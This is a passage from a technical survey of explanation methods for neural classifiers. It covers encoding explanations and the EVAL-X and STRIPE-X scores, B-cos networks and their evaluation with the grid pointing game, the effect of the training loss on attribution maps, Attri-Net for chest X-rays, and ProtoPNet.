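
Preserving the distribution clearly helped only on the retinal photographs, where REAL-X did worse than most of the class-dependent methods. According to the theory, the best possible method for this score preserves the distribution, but existing methods do not optimise the score directly.

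### Why depending on the class is not a fault

A map that shows which features support class A has to depend on A, and keeping only its top features should raise A's probability. Wang and Wang used this effect as a test. They kept only the regions that favoured one species of bird, and the network's probability for that species rose. This was good evidence about which regions the network associates with that species, but not evidence that the bird belonged to it.

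Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that class-dependent maps are useful when people want to explain the same class for every input. For example, a chemist may want to know which parts of each molecule raise its predicted chance of inhibiting a bacterium. For other uses, they warn that people would need to look at the maps for all the classes, which may be too demanding.

A distribution-preserving attribution requires only one map, but that map is not class-discriminative. In the example, it would select features 2 and 3 without showing which class each one supports. The contrastive map from the first section, (0, 2, −1), selects the same two features when ranked by absolute size and keeps the probability of A at 0.73, but its signs also show which class each feature supports. In this simple case, the false certainty comes from discarding the evidence against A, as Grad-CAM does in its final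 step, and not from computing the map for a particular class.

### A formal definition of encoding

Let E_v be 1 if the explainer selects the set of features v and 0 otherwise. Puli and colleagues call an explanation encoding if, for some selections that actually occur, the label still depends statistically on E_v once the values of the features in v are known.

One of their examples has three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. If *c* is 1, the label equals *a* 90% of the time, and if *c* is 0, it equals *b* 90% of the time. An explainer shows *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0, but never shows *c*. Someone who knows only that *a* is 1 should give label 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. Someone who also knows that the explainer showed *a* can infer that *c* is 1 and raise the probability to 0.9.

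EVAL-X uses the value 0.7, so it gives no credit for the code. But it can still prefer an encoding explanation to one that encodes nothing. Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is the mutual information between the label and E_v, given the values shown, multiplied by a constant, which they set to 20. In this example, the scores are:

| Features shown | EVAL-X score | Encoded information | STRIPE-X score |
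|---|---|---|---|
| c, with a or b | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| a or b, without c | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But a limit on the number of features can make that score unattainable, as it does here if the explainer may show only one. In an image experiment, the colour of one patch controlled which of two animal pictures determined the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always picked the relevant animal and left out the colour, as an encoding explanation would. Training on random masks therefore doesn't guarantee that REAL-X avoids encoding.

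*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports another weakness of EVAL-X. The paper's explanations for predictions on film reviews used words associated with the predicted label, chosen without examining how the model had used them. With ten tokens (words or parts of words) per review, these explanations reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X and passed as non-encoding.

Language models can also produce encoding explanations. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge reviews that described a day with one adjective and a film with another. A second sentence either left the adjectives as they were or swapped them. They told the model to select every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the second sentence, which was needed to know which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, while an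 explanation that encodes nothing would score at least −0.69. However, STRIPE-X depends on estimated probabilities, so a poor estimate could also lower the score.

### Joint training with random replacements

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&amp;Seek*, argue that joint training can be safe if the masks are hard to detect. Instead of a fixed value, their method mixes each feature x_j with a random value x̂_j drawn from the same feature's distribution:

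z_j = m_j · x_j + (1 − m_j) · x̂_j

The selector sets each m_j to a value between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives only z. Because the mixing is smooth, ordinary gradient descent can train both networks together.

On synthetic data like that of *Have We Learned to Explain?*, the theory predicts that a leaking method can, in half of all cases, omit the feature that switches between rules. INVASE selected this feature about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%, while REAL-X and Hide&Seek both selected it at a median rate of 100%. Hide&Seek took 5 seconds to run, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X, and generally found more of the other relevant features.

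The guarantee against leakage requires masks of only 0s and 1s, and replacement values that fit the remaining features, but Hide&Seek uses partial masks and draws each replacement value independently. It still selected the switching feature more than 99.4% of the time when the features were strongly correlated. Images may be harder, because a random pixel in a clear sky is easy to spot.

### Masks that preserve every class probability

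Whether preserving all the class probabilities prevents encoding depends on how they are computed. If the true probabilities given only the values of the visible features are the same as those given the whole input, the explanation has the best possible EVAL-X score, so by Puli and colleagues' theorem it cannot encode. In their three-feature example, such an explanation would have to show c. The theorem does not apply if the match is only approximate.

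Distractor Erasure Tuning, by Bhalla and colleagues, is closer to L2X's joint training because it retrains the network on the masked images and preserves the retrained network's outputs. In the cat and dog example, the network could treat complete photographs as before and also learn to output its usual cat probabilities whenever only a pixel on the left is visible. If all cat photographs had the same class probabilities, and likewise all dog photographs, a one-pixel mask would preserve every probability and both terms of the training loss would be zero. The gap in the method's theorem, described in the previous section, allows this kind of solution.

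The experiments suggest that Distractor Erasure Tuning did not rely mainly on such a code. Its masks overlapped well with the known signals and also did well on the original networks, which could not have learned a code. Scoring the masks with EVAL-X would test this more directly.

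## B-cos networks: explanations built into the computation

In L2X and INVASE, a black box selects the features that the explanation shows. B-cos networks take in every pixel without a selector, and their explanations consist of the weights they end up applying to those pixels. A B-cos network matched Distractor Erasure Tuning at locating the digits in Hard MNIST.

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced the design in *B-cos Networks* (2022). They replaced the basic unit of the network to make the network's own computation easier to read, rather than looking for a better way to explain existing networks.

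### The B-cos unit

An ordinary neuron multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. For an input x and weights w, this sum equals

w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w)

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A neuron with large weights can therefore respond strongly to an input that matches its weights poorly.

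A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weights at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B:

B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|^B · sign(cos(x, w))

With B = 1, the unit is linear. With B = 2, an input at a cosine of 0.5 to the weights gives an output of 0.25 times the input's length ‖x‖, compared with 0.5 times for a linear unit. At a cosine of 0.1, the output is 0.01 times the length instead of 0.1. The output cannot exceed ‖x‖, and it reaches this limit only if the input and the weights point in the same direction. Because the unit is non-linear when B is greater than 1, the network does not need ReLU.

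Böhle and colleagues also encode each pixel as six numbers instead of three: its red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each of these. In the usual encoding, a black pixel is three zeros, so it could not contribute to any class. The six numbers also make it possible to draw the weights in colour, so an explanation can look like a picture of the object.

### One linear map for each input

The formula for the unit can be rewritten as

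B-cos(x; w) = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (w · x)

This is a linear unit whose weights shrink when they match the input poorly. For a given input, the shrinking factors are just numbers, so each layer j multiplies its input by a matrix W_j. Multiplying all these matrices together gives a single matrix:

f(x) = W_L · … · W_2 · W_1 · x = W(x) · x

W(x) has one row for each class. Multiplying each entry in the row by the corresponding input value gives that value's contribution, and the contributions add up to the logit. Nothing is left over, because the layers have no constant terms. (The network adds one constant, the same for every class, before it converts the logits to probabilities.)

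A network with one layer, two classes and B = 2 shows the arithmetic. The input is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Linear response | 5 | 3 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.6 |
| Logit | 5 | 1.8 |
| Row of W(x) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0) |
| Contributions | (1.8, 3.2) | (1.8, 0) |

Subtracting B's contributions from A's gives (0, 3.2), which sums to the whole gap between the logits. Any B-cos network can therefore provide contrastive maps through this subtraction alone.

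The z-plus rule of layer-wise relevance propagation also multiplies a chain of matrices that are the same for every class, and its maps for different classes were almost identical. But Sixt and colleagues' convergence theorem requires matrices without negative entries, and the matrices of a B-cos network have negative entries wherever the weights are negative.

### What the exact sum guarantees

An exact map covers the whole network, whereas Grad-CAM usually covers only the last few layers. The exact map also assigns zero contribution to any pixel that has no connection to the logit.

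The contributions do not show what would happen if the input changed, because W(x) would change as well. If feature 2 in the example is erased, leaving the input (3, 0), B's logit rises to 3 and A's falls to 1.08, because the input now matches B's weights perfectly and A's poorly. Subtracting feature 2's contributions from the original logits would instead give 1.8 for both classes. Feature 2 was therefore lowering B's logit even though its contribution to B was zero.

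Many different maps can also have the correct sum. The following three all add up to B's logit of 1.8:

| Map for class B | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos contributions | 1.80 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2.95 | −1.15 |
| Logit divided in proportion to the squared inputs | 0.65 | 1.15 |

Gradient times input accounts for how the cosine changes with each feature, whereas the B-cos map treats the cosine as fixed, much as DAVE treats the input-dependent matrix in a transformer layer. The last map uses only the logit and the input, so anyone could compute it for any network. It would always have the right sum, but it gives no information about the network.

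Exact summaries aren't unique to B-cos networks either. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, note that a ReLU network also computes W(x) · x + b(x), where W(x) is the gradient and b(x) collects the effects of the constant terms. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), which applies the design to image generators, attributes the summary's completeness to the removal of b(x). But removing the constant terms from a ReLU network would also make its summary complete, and Arya and colleagues report that the resulting maps are often still hard to interpret. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to graphs, attributes the difference to the alignment between weights and inputs. The case for B-cos networks therefore depends mostly on how training changes the weights.

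A B-cos network fits the usual definition of an inherently interpretable model because its explanation is part of the computation. But it is interpretable in a weaker sense than Rudin's three rules for predicting re-arrest. A reader can apply those rules to a new defendant, but W(x) describes the network's computation on only one image, and it depends on cosines in every layer, which nobody can follow by reading them.

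### Why the weights come to resemble the class

Böhle and colleagues train their networks with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Reducing this loss requires raising the logit of the correct class and lowering the others. Since no unit's output can exceed the length of its input, a high logit requires good alignment in every layer. Training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns typical of the class, and a larger B strengthens this effect. On CIFAR-10, networks with a higher B located objects better, but accuracy fell from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5.

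In a small experiment, Böhle and colleagues trained single units to separate a cluster of red points from another cluster. They used two tasks, with the same red cluster but a different second cluster. The linear classifier's weights changed with the second cluster, but the weights of a B-cos unit with a high B pointed at the red cluster in both tasks. The researchers call the linear explanation discriminative and the B-cos explanation similarity-based.

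This matters for similar classes, because a map based on similarity shows the parts of a photograph that look like a blue grosbeak, presumably including the blue body it shares with the grandala. To see what separates the two species, a reader would still have to subtract one map from the other. Böhle and colleagues do this for a few images with two likely classes and find evidence for both in each image, but they judge the differences by eye. Nobody seems to have evaluated B-cos networks with the blurring test that Wang and Wang used on similar birds.

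The explanations can also reveal shortcuts. In one B-cos DenseNet-121, a neuron responded to text and watermarks. The 500 images that activated it most came from only a fraction of the classes, so watermarks were probably a useful clue to the label. In some pictures of gondolas and golf carts, the weights matched the background as well as the object. Böhle and colleagues expect this, because nothing in the training discourages the network from using the background.

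On ImageNet, most of their B-cos networks were slightly less accurate than the conventional versions:

| Network | Conventional | B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| InceptionNet | 77.3% | 75.4% |

A longer training run brought the B-cos DenseNet up to 74.4%, the same as the conventional one. But each neuron in these networks uses the larger output of two B-cos units, which doubles the DenseNet's size from 7.9 million parameters to 15.8 million. A B-cos version with 8.0 million parameters reached 73.2%. The extra computation also made training and prediction up to 60% slower than in conventional networks of the same size, although the researchers expected better code to reduce the slowdown.

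### The grid pointing game

Böhle and colleagues tested the maps with the grid pointing game, which they had introduced a year earlier with a related kind of network. Wróbel and colleagues later used the same kind of test on DAVE. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Choose images that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence.
2. Tile images of different classes into a grid, usually 3 × 3 or 2 × 2, and feed the grid to the network as one picture.
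3. Compute a map for the class of each tile.
4. Divide the positive attribution inside that tile by the positive attribution in the whole grid.

A perfect map scores 100%. A map that does not depend on the class scores 11% on average with nine tiles and 25% with four, however well it outlines the objects. The game therefore tests class discrimination better than checking whether a map highlights the main object in a photograph.

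The evaluation in the original paper used 500 grids of nine images. The B-cos maps scored close to perfect on all four architectures, and no post hoc method did better, whether applied to the B-cos network or to its conventional counterpart. LIME and Grad-CAM often scored well, but their results varied a lot from grid to grid.

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, extended the design to newer architectures by adding normalisation and attention layers. Arya and colleagues later measured these networks on the same game, with nine tiles:

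| Network | Accuracy, conventional | Accuracy, B-cos | Grid score, conventional | Grid score, B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 21.2% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 24.8% | 90.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 20.2% | 92.3% |

The conventional scores are for gradient times input. This is the closest equivalent in a ReLU network to the B-cos map, but it is a weak post hoc method. In Arya and colleagues' comparison, Grad-CAM and five other post hoc methods also scored well below converted B-cos networks.

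The classes in a grid occupy different places, as in most tests of Grad-CAM, so a high score does not show that a map can distinguish two bird species by wing colour. A faithful map can also get a low score. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the network may use features of one dog as evidence for the other breed, and a faithful map would then highlight both tiles.

### Comparing methods at the same depth

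In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) addressed this ambiguity by controlling which tiles could affect each class score. In their DiFull setting, each of the four tiles passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier. A tile therefore cannot influence another tile's score, so any attribution it receives in that other tile's map is certainly wrong. The researchers also put the same class in two opposite corners to detect methods that highlight everything resembling the class, whether or not the score depends on it.

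The experiments used VGG11 and ResNet-18 on images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, with 2,000 maps per method in each setting. Gradient-based methods did almost perfectly in DiFull, because the gradient at a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM did worse than on ordinary grids. Because it averages the gradients over the whole image before using them, it highlighted both copies of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips this averaging, did not have this problem. RISE, which scores pixels by covering random parts of the image, did poorly in every setting.

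*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), a later extension of the work, acknowledges that DiFull is artificial. Rao and colleagues therefore tried a milder version, DiPart, which gives each tile its own classifier but keeps the connections between neighbouring tiles. The results were very similar.

On ordinary grids, the ranking of the methods reversed. Grad-CAM did well, while gradient-based maps of the pixels were so noisy that positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the correct tile as inside it. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from the layer it explains. It usually explains only the end of the network, which is a much easier task. When Rao and colleagues applied all the methods to the last convolutional layer, gradient times input and integrated gradients scored about as well as Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM did very badly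 when they applied it to early layers.

They also found that blurring pixel maps improves them and takes little computation. The grid score counts only positive attribution, and in a noisy map positive and negative pixels lie side by side. Blurring makes them cancel, so the remaining positive attribution is mostly in the correct tile. On VGG11, blurred integrated gradients at the pixel level scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. However, the blur was wider than a tile, so it removed most of the fine detail that makes pixel maps attractive.

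Blurring gradient-times-input attributions worked on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18. The researchers suspected batch normalisation, which centres the values in each layer on zero and so makes the sign of a contribution nearly arbitrary. When they added batch normalisation to VGG11, the benefit of blurring disappeared too. A detail of the architecture can therefore determine whether a post hoc method works.

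These tests did not include B-cos networks. A B-cos map would pass DiFull because a disconnected pixel has an entry of zero in W(x), but plain gradients pass for the same reason. The B-cos networks' score of about 90% on ordinary grids is more impressive, because their maps explain every layer down to the pixels. Böhle and colleagues also blurred the maps in their own tests, but only over patches of 15 × 15 pixels on ImageNet, a size they call negligible compared with that of the images.

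### Converting a trained network

Training a B-cos network from scratch discards the work of training the existing network, which is a serious drawback for large models. Arya and colleagues therefore developed B-cosification, a way to convert trained networks. They observed that an ordinary network is already a B-cos network with B = 1 and some constant terms, once its first layer is changed slightly to accept six colour values per pixel. The conversion sets B to 2, removes the constant terms and fine-tunes the network for 90 epochs (passes through the training data). The network keeps its ReLUs and doesn't need weights of length 1.

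The table shows accuracy on ImageNet. "Stronger weights" means that the original network was trained for longer and with a more elaborate procedure. ViT-Ti, ViT-S and ViT-L are vision transformers of increasing size.

| Network | Original | Original after 90 more epochs | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 71.0% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
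| ResNet-50, stronger weights | 80.9% | 77.7% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 76.1% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3% | 72.1% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 76.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% |
| ViT-L | 75.8% | 75.7% | 75.1% | 75.5% |

Converted networks were on average 2.5 percentage points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch. They reached the same accuracy about five times faster on average, and up to nine times faster, not counting the time spent training the original networks. For the two largest transformers with convolutional first layers, the converted networks did not reach the accuracy of those trained from scratch.

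The paper also reports that five of the twelve converted networks were more accurate than the originals. This comparison favours conversion because the converted networks had 90 more epochs of training. When the originals got the same extra training, they were more accurate than the converted versions in ten of twelve cases, usually by less than one point but by 2.8 points for ViT-Ti. The extra training also explains most of the apparent 3.6-point loss for the ResNet-50 with stronger weights. That network lost 3.2 points from fine-tuning alone, so conversion accounts for only about 0.4.

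The grid scores of the converted convolutional networks were between 87% and 92%, about the same as for B-cos networks trained from scratch. Arya and colleagues changed one element at a time to see where the improvement came from. On ResNet-18, the power B had a large effect:

| B | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.7% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| Grid score | 33.8% | 68.1% | 84.2% | 86.6% | 87.4% |

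Alignment pressure therefore improved the maps a great deal without lowering accuracy, which is good evidence for the central idea of B-cos networks.

Other results show that the grid score does not measure exactness. A ResNet-18 scored 46.8% with constant terms and 87.4% without them, but a ResNet-50 scored almost the same with them (92.6%) as without them (92.7%), even though its map leaves out part of the logit when the constant terms are kept.

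B-cos networks also need a version of batch normalisation that does not centre values on zero. With the standard version, the grid score of a converted ResNet-18 fell from 86.8% to 28.8%, while its accuracy fell by only half a point. This supports Rao and colleagues' explanation of why blurring failed on ResNet-18. The subtracted average acts like a constant term, so the contributions no longer account for the whole logit.

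Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify pictures from a written description of each class. A user can enter "a photo of a cow" and get a map for that phrase, so the target class can be anything the user can describe. On ImageNet, the original model classified 60% of images correctly this way, and a version converted with ImageNet pictures classified 59% correctly. Accuracy fell further on more specialised tasks, from 54% to 37% on car models and from 58% to 38% on handwritten digits.

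The maps for CLIP's final output were spread widely over the image. Giving more weight to the parts of the image that best matched the text made the maps much sharper. However, the sharper maps are exact explanations of the reweighted score, not of the original score that CLIP uses for its prediction.

As with Distractor Erasure Tuning, the maps of a converted network may not explain the decisions of the original.

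### The loss used to train the last layer

Conventional ImageNet classifiers usually use a softmax cross-entropy loss for training, while B-cos networks use binary cross-entropy. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of loss alone has a large effect on attribution maps.

The reason is the logit-shift problem that Srinivas and Fleuret described. Ordinary cross-entropy is −log p_t, where p_t is the softmax probability of the correct class, so it doesn't change if every logit rises by the same amount. Binary cross-entropy is

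−Σ_c [t_c · log σ(S_c) + (1 − t_c) · log(1 − σ(S_c))]

where t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns each logit into a separate probability. These probabilities do not have to add up to 1. Suppose the correct class is A in the three-feature classifier from the first section, and a shared term raises both logits by 10.

| Logits of A and B | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
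|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 0.31 | 4.02 |
| 15 and 14 | 0.31 | 14.00 |

Binary cross-entropy penalises the shared term because that term raises the score of a wrong class. This encourages the network to rely on features specific to each class.

Gairola and colleagues first showed how much the shared term can matter. They built two final layers that gave the same softmax probabilities for every image, then used layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a map for a bighorn sheep with each layer. One map had a grid score of 65.7% and the other 11.9%.

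They then trained new final layers on networks whose other weights were frozen. Most of these networks had learned from unlabeled images through MoCov2, BYOL or DINO. The table gives the grid scores for ResNet-50 networks. The relevance maps explain conventional networks, and the B-cos maps explain B-cos versions.

| Pretraining | Relevance maps, cross-entropy | Relevance maps, binary | B-cos maps, cross-entropy | B-cos maps, binary |
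|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% | 48% | 81% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% | 43% | 71% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% | 43% | 80% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% | – | – |

With ordinary cross-entropy, the B-cos maps scored no better than the relevance maps of conventional networks. With binary cross-entropy, both kinds of map improved by about 20 to 40 points, and the conventional DINO network beat its B-cos counterpart by 12 points. The loss affected the maps more than the pretraining method did, even though changing the loss left each network's other layers the same.

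These results complicate the claim that B-cos networks are far easier to explain than conventional ones. The original comparison used B-cos networks trained with binary cross-entropy and conventional networks probably trained with softmax, so the loss may account for some of the gap. It cannot account for all of it, because raising B from 1 to 2 more than doubled the grid score of the converted ResNet-18. But that experiment measured only the network's own linear map, so a good post hoc method on a conventional network may come much closer to a B-cos map once both networks use the same loss.

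Switching to binary cross-entropy changed the accuracy of three vision transformers only slightly, by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points, and raised the grid score of a method that traces attention through the layers by 4 to 16 points. However, Grad-CAM and gradient times input improved consistently only on B-cos networks. Binary cross-entropy also doesn't make a map contrastive, since each logit still measures the support for one class alone.

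Gairola and colleagues found a further use for B-cos layers. They replaced the single final layer with three B-cos layers and left the conventional network underneath unchanged. With integrated gradients, the results were as follows:

| Pretraining | Accuracy, one layer | Accuracy, three B-cos layers | Grid score, one layer | Grid score, three B-cos layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCov2 | 66.9% | 71.3% | 69% | 83% |
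| BYOL | 69.3% | 72.1% | 83% | 85% |
| DINO | 70.6% | 73.1% | 70% | 89% |

Adding conventional layers instead lowered the grid scores on ImageNet, so the improvement did not come from depth alone. The resulting models are hybrids. Their last layers are built to be interpretable, but tracing the explanation back through the rest of the network still requires a post hoc method.

### Language models, X-rays and concepts

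*B-cos LM* (2025) converts BERT and two similar language models to B-cos networks and evaluates their explanations with two versions of the deletion test. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction's probability when the highest-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. The B-cos explanations beat the best post hoc methods on conventional models by an average of 14.63 points in comprehensiveness. They also did considerably better on a text version of the grid pointing game, and people found them easier to interpret.

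The sufficiency scores were negative, so the selected words alone made the model more confident than the full text did. The paper presents this as a strength, but it could also be the false certainty that Jethani and colleagues warned of in maps for a single class.

The results are less favourable on chest X-rays, where the signs of disease may cover only a small part of the image. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) measured the share of positive attribution inside the marked regions and the overlap between map and region. In one set of results, the scores were:

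| Network and map | Share inside the region | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, gradient times input | 8.5% | 0.9% |
| Conventional, Grad-CAM | 14.1% | 15.6% |
| B-cos, own map | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| B-cos with changes to reduce artefacts, own map | 16.2% | 4.6% |

The B-cos maps were clearly better than gradient times input, but only the modified version placed more of its attribution in the right region than Grad-CAM did. The low overlap may be partly due to the shape of the maps, since fine lines cannot fill a marked area. Even so, scores near 90% on grids of everyday photographs evidently do not generalize to medical images.

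A B-cos map also doesn't show which concepts the network detects in the highlighted pixels. *FaCT* (2025) tries to fill this gap by adding sparse autoencoders, which break down a layer's activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a wheel. Because the autoencoders have no constant terms and the other layers are B-cos layers, the model can divide a logit exactly among concepts and then trace each concept back to the pixels. Two classes that depend on the same region could then have different explanations if they draw on different concepts there. The division is exact even if a feature doesn't match a recognisable concept, so someone still has to check what each one represents.

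## Attri-Net, prototype networks and interpretable language models

A B-cos network summarises its whole computation on an image in one exact map. Other interpretable models calculate the prediction from something a person can inspect, such as a map of a disease, a set of typical bird parts or a list of concepts. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) count a design as intrinsically interpretable if it computes its output through such components, so that changing them changes the prediction. The models below meet this condition, but each still uses a deep network to compute the components.

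### Attri-Net: a map for each disease

Chest X-rays often show several diseases at once, so a classifier has to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each. *Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that produces a map for each disease and uses only that map to predict whether the disease is present.

For disease c, a generator network computes the changes M_c(x) that would remove the signs of the disease from an image x:

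x̂ = x + M_c(x)

A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the altered images from real X-rays of patients without the disease, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as real. Training also penalises large changes, twice as heavily for patients without the disease, because their images should need almost no change. A single generator handles all the diseases because it receives a code specifying which one to remove.

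Eckstein and colleagues also compared images with translated versions, but they did so to explain an existing classifier. In Attri-Net, the comparison is part of the prediction. The model averages the map over blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and computes

p_c = σ(Σ_ij w_ij · m_ij)

where m_ij is the average of the map in one block, w_ij is a learned weight, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The images measure 320 × 320 pixels, so each disease needs only 100 weights. The contributions w_ij · m_ij add up to the logit exactly.

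Users see the weighted map at full resolution but without its negative values, so, like a Grad-CAM map, it leaves out the evidence against the disease. The map's fine detail affects the prediction only through the average of each block.

Sun and colleagues tested the model on five diseases in each of three datasets. They also trained versions with guidance, an extra term that penalises attribution outside the area where doctors marked the disease. Only VinDr-CXR has such marks for every image. For approximate guidance, they mostly merged the marks from a few dozen patients per disease into one typical area. The table shows AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the patients.

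| Model | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (black box) | 0.875 | 0.778 | 0.764 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.866 | 0.757 | 0.836 |
| Attri-Net | 0.873 | 0.779 | 0.789 |
| Attri-Net, approximate guidance | 0.848 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| Attri-Net, full guidance | – | – | 0.782 |

Attri-Net was about as accurate as the black box, a ResNet-50, on two datasets and more accurate on the third, where the B-cos network beat both. However, there are stronger black boxes, such as the winner of a CheXpert competition, which scored 0.930.

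### What the tests of Attri-Net measure

Sun and colleagues evaluated the maps with two measures. Class sensitivity, adapted from the grid pointing game, uses four patients, only one of whom has the disease. It is the share of the disease's attribution that falls on that patient, so identical maps would score 0.25. Disease sensitivity is the share of attribution inside the area that doctors marked.

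| Method | Class sensitivity, CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR | Disease sensitivity, CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.191 | 0.225 | 0.176 | 0.192 | 0.125 | 0.061 |
| SHAP | 0.351 | 0.434 | 0.306 | 0.219 | 0.278 | 0.067 |
| B-cos | 0.266 | 0.276 | 0.240 | 0.259 | 0.235 | 0.089 |
| Attri-Net | 0.684 | 0.951 | 0.862 | 0.207 | 0.158 | 0.075 |
| Attri-Net, approximate guidance | 0.622 | 0.965 | 0.920 | 0.400 | 0.327 | 0.156 |
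| Attri-Net, full guidance | – | – | 0.872 | – | – | 0.204 |

The paper concludes that Attri-Net substantially outperforms all the baselines on both measures, but for disease sensitivity this is true only with guidance. Without guidance, the B-cos maps located the disease better than Attri-Net did on all three datasets.

Some improvement in disease sensitivity was to be expected, because it measures attribution inside the marked area and the guidance term rewards exactly that. The test patients were different from those whose marks guided the training, but organs occupy nearly the same place in every chest X-ray, so the model may partly have learned where a disease usually appears.

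The high class sensitivity also follows closely from the training, which uses a penalty to push the maps of patients without the disease towards blank. On ChestX-ray8, adding this penalty raised class sensitivity from 0.665 to 0.954, while disease sensitivity fell from 0.211 to 0.178.

Despite its name, class sensitivity does not compare the maps for two diseases in the same patient. A generator that marked every abnormality, whichever disease it had to remove, could still score well if the other three patients were healthy. In the paper's example images, the maps for different diseases highlight different areas, but Sun and colleagues judged this by eye.

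### How far the explanation reaches

The sum over 100 blocks fully explains how Attri-Net computes its prediction from the map, but not how the generator, a deep network that takes the whole X-ray as input, produced the map.

In a shortcut experiment, Sun and colleagues printed the text "CXR-ROOM1" on half the CheXpert images of patients with an enlarged heart, so that the text predicted the diagnosis. During training, Attri-Net learns an average map for each disease, which is meant to explain the model as a whole. The text was legible in the average map for an enlarged heart, and the map's top 10% of pixels covered 74.7% of the text. A user could have found this shortcut without knowing where to look, which is an advantage over inspecting one patient at a time.

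The researchers then retrained the model with guidance that excluded the area of the text, and the share fell to 0.2%. They take this as a sign that the model depended less on the text. But the generator could still detect the text and produce a larger change over the heart in response. The classifier would then use only the heart blocks, and the map would look medically sensible even though the text had determined the prediction. Erasing the text from the test images and measuring the change in the predictions would be a more direct check.

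Attri-Net carries the same risk as L2X, whose selector learned to signal the label through its choice of pixels. Attri-Net's generator also receives training signals from the classifier, which can push it to encode the answer in the map. The discriminator counteracts this by requiring the changes to produce a realistic image without the disease. Sun and colleagues also trained a version with the classification loss alone, so nothing required its maps to show a disease. Its AUC on ChestX-ray8 was still 0.756, compared with 0.779 for the unguided model. Good classification performance is therefore weak evidence that the maps show what they appear to show.

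### ProtoPNet: comparing parts of a bird

ProtoPNet explains its predictions by comparison with training images. Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, introduced it in *This Looks Like That* (2019). The network learns several prototypes for each class, which are lists of numbers in the same internal space as its late feature maps. To classify a photograph, it compares each prototype with the features at every position and keeps the best match. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, write the score of prototype k of class c as

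s_ck = max over positions (h, w) of g(F_hw, p_ck)

where F_hw holds the features at one position, p_ck is the prototype and g measures similarity. A linear layer combines these scores into logits. To make a prototype visible, training replaces it with the most similar features from a real image of its class, so the explanation can show the matching part of that image.

The blue grosbeak and the grandala, whose Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical, show the appeal of this design. Suppose each species has one prototype for the body and one for the wing, and each logit is the sum of the species' own two scores. For a photograph of a grosbeak, the scores might be:

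| Species | Body | Wing | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue grosbeak | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Grandala | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The whole gap of 0.6 comes from the wing. The reader can compare the two wing prototypes, whereas a heat map could show only that the wing mattered.

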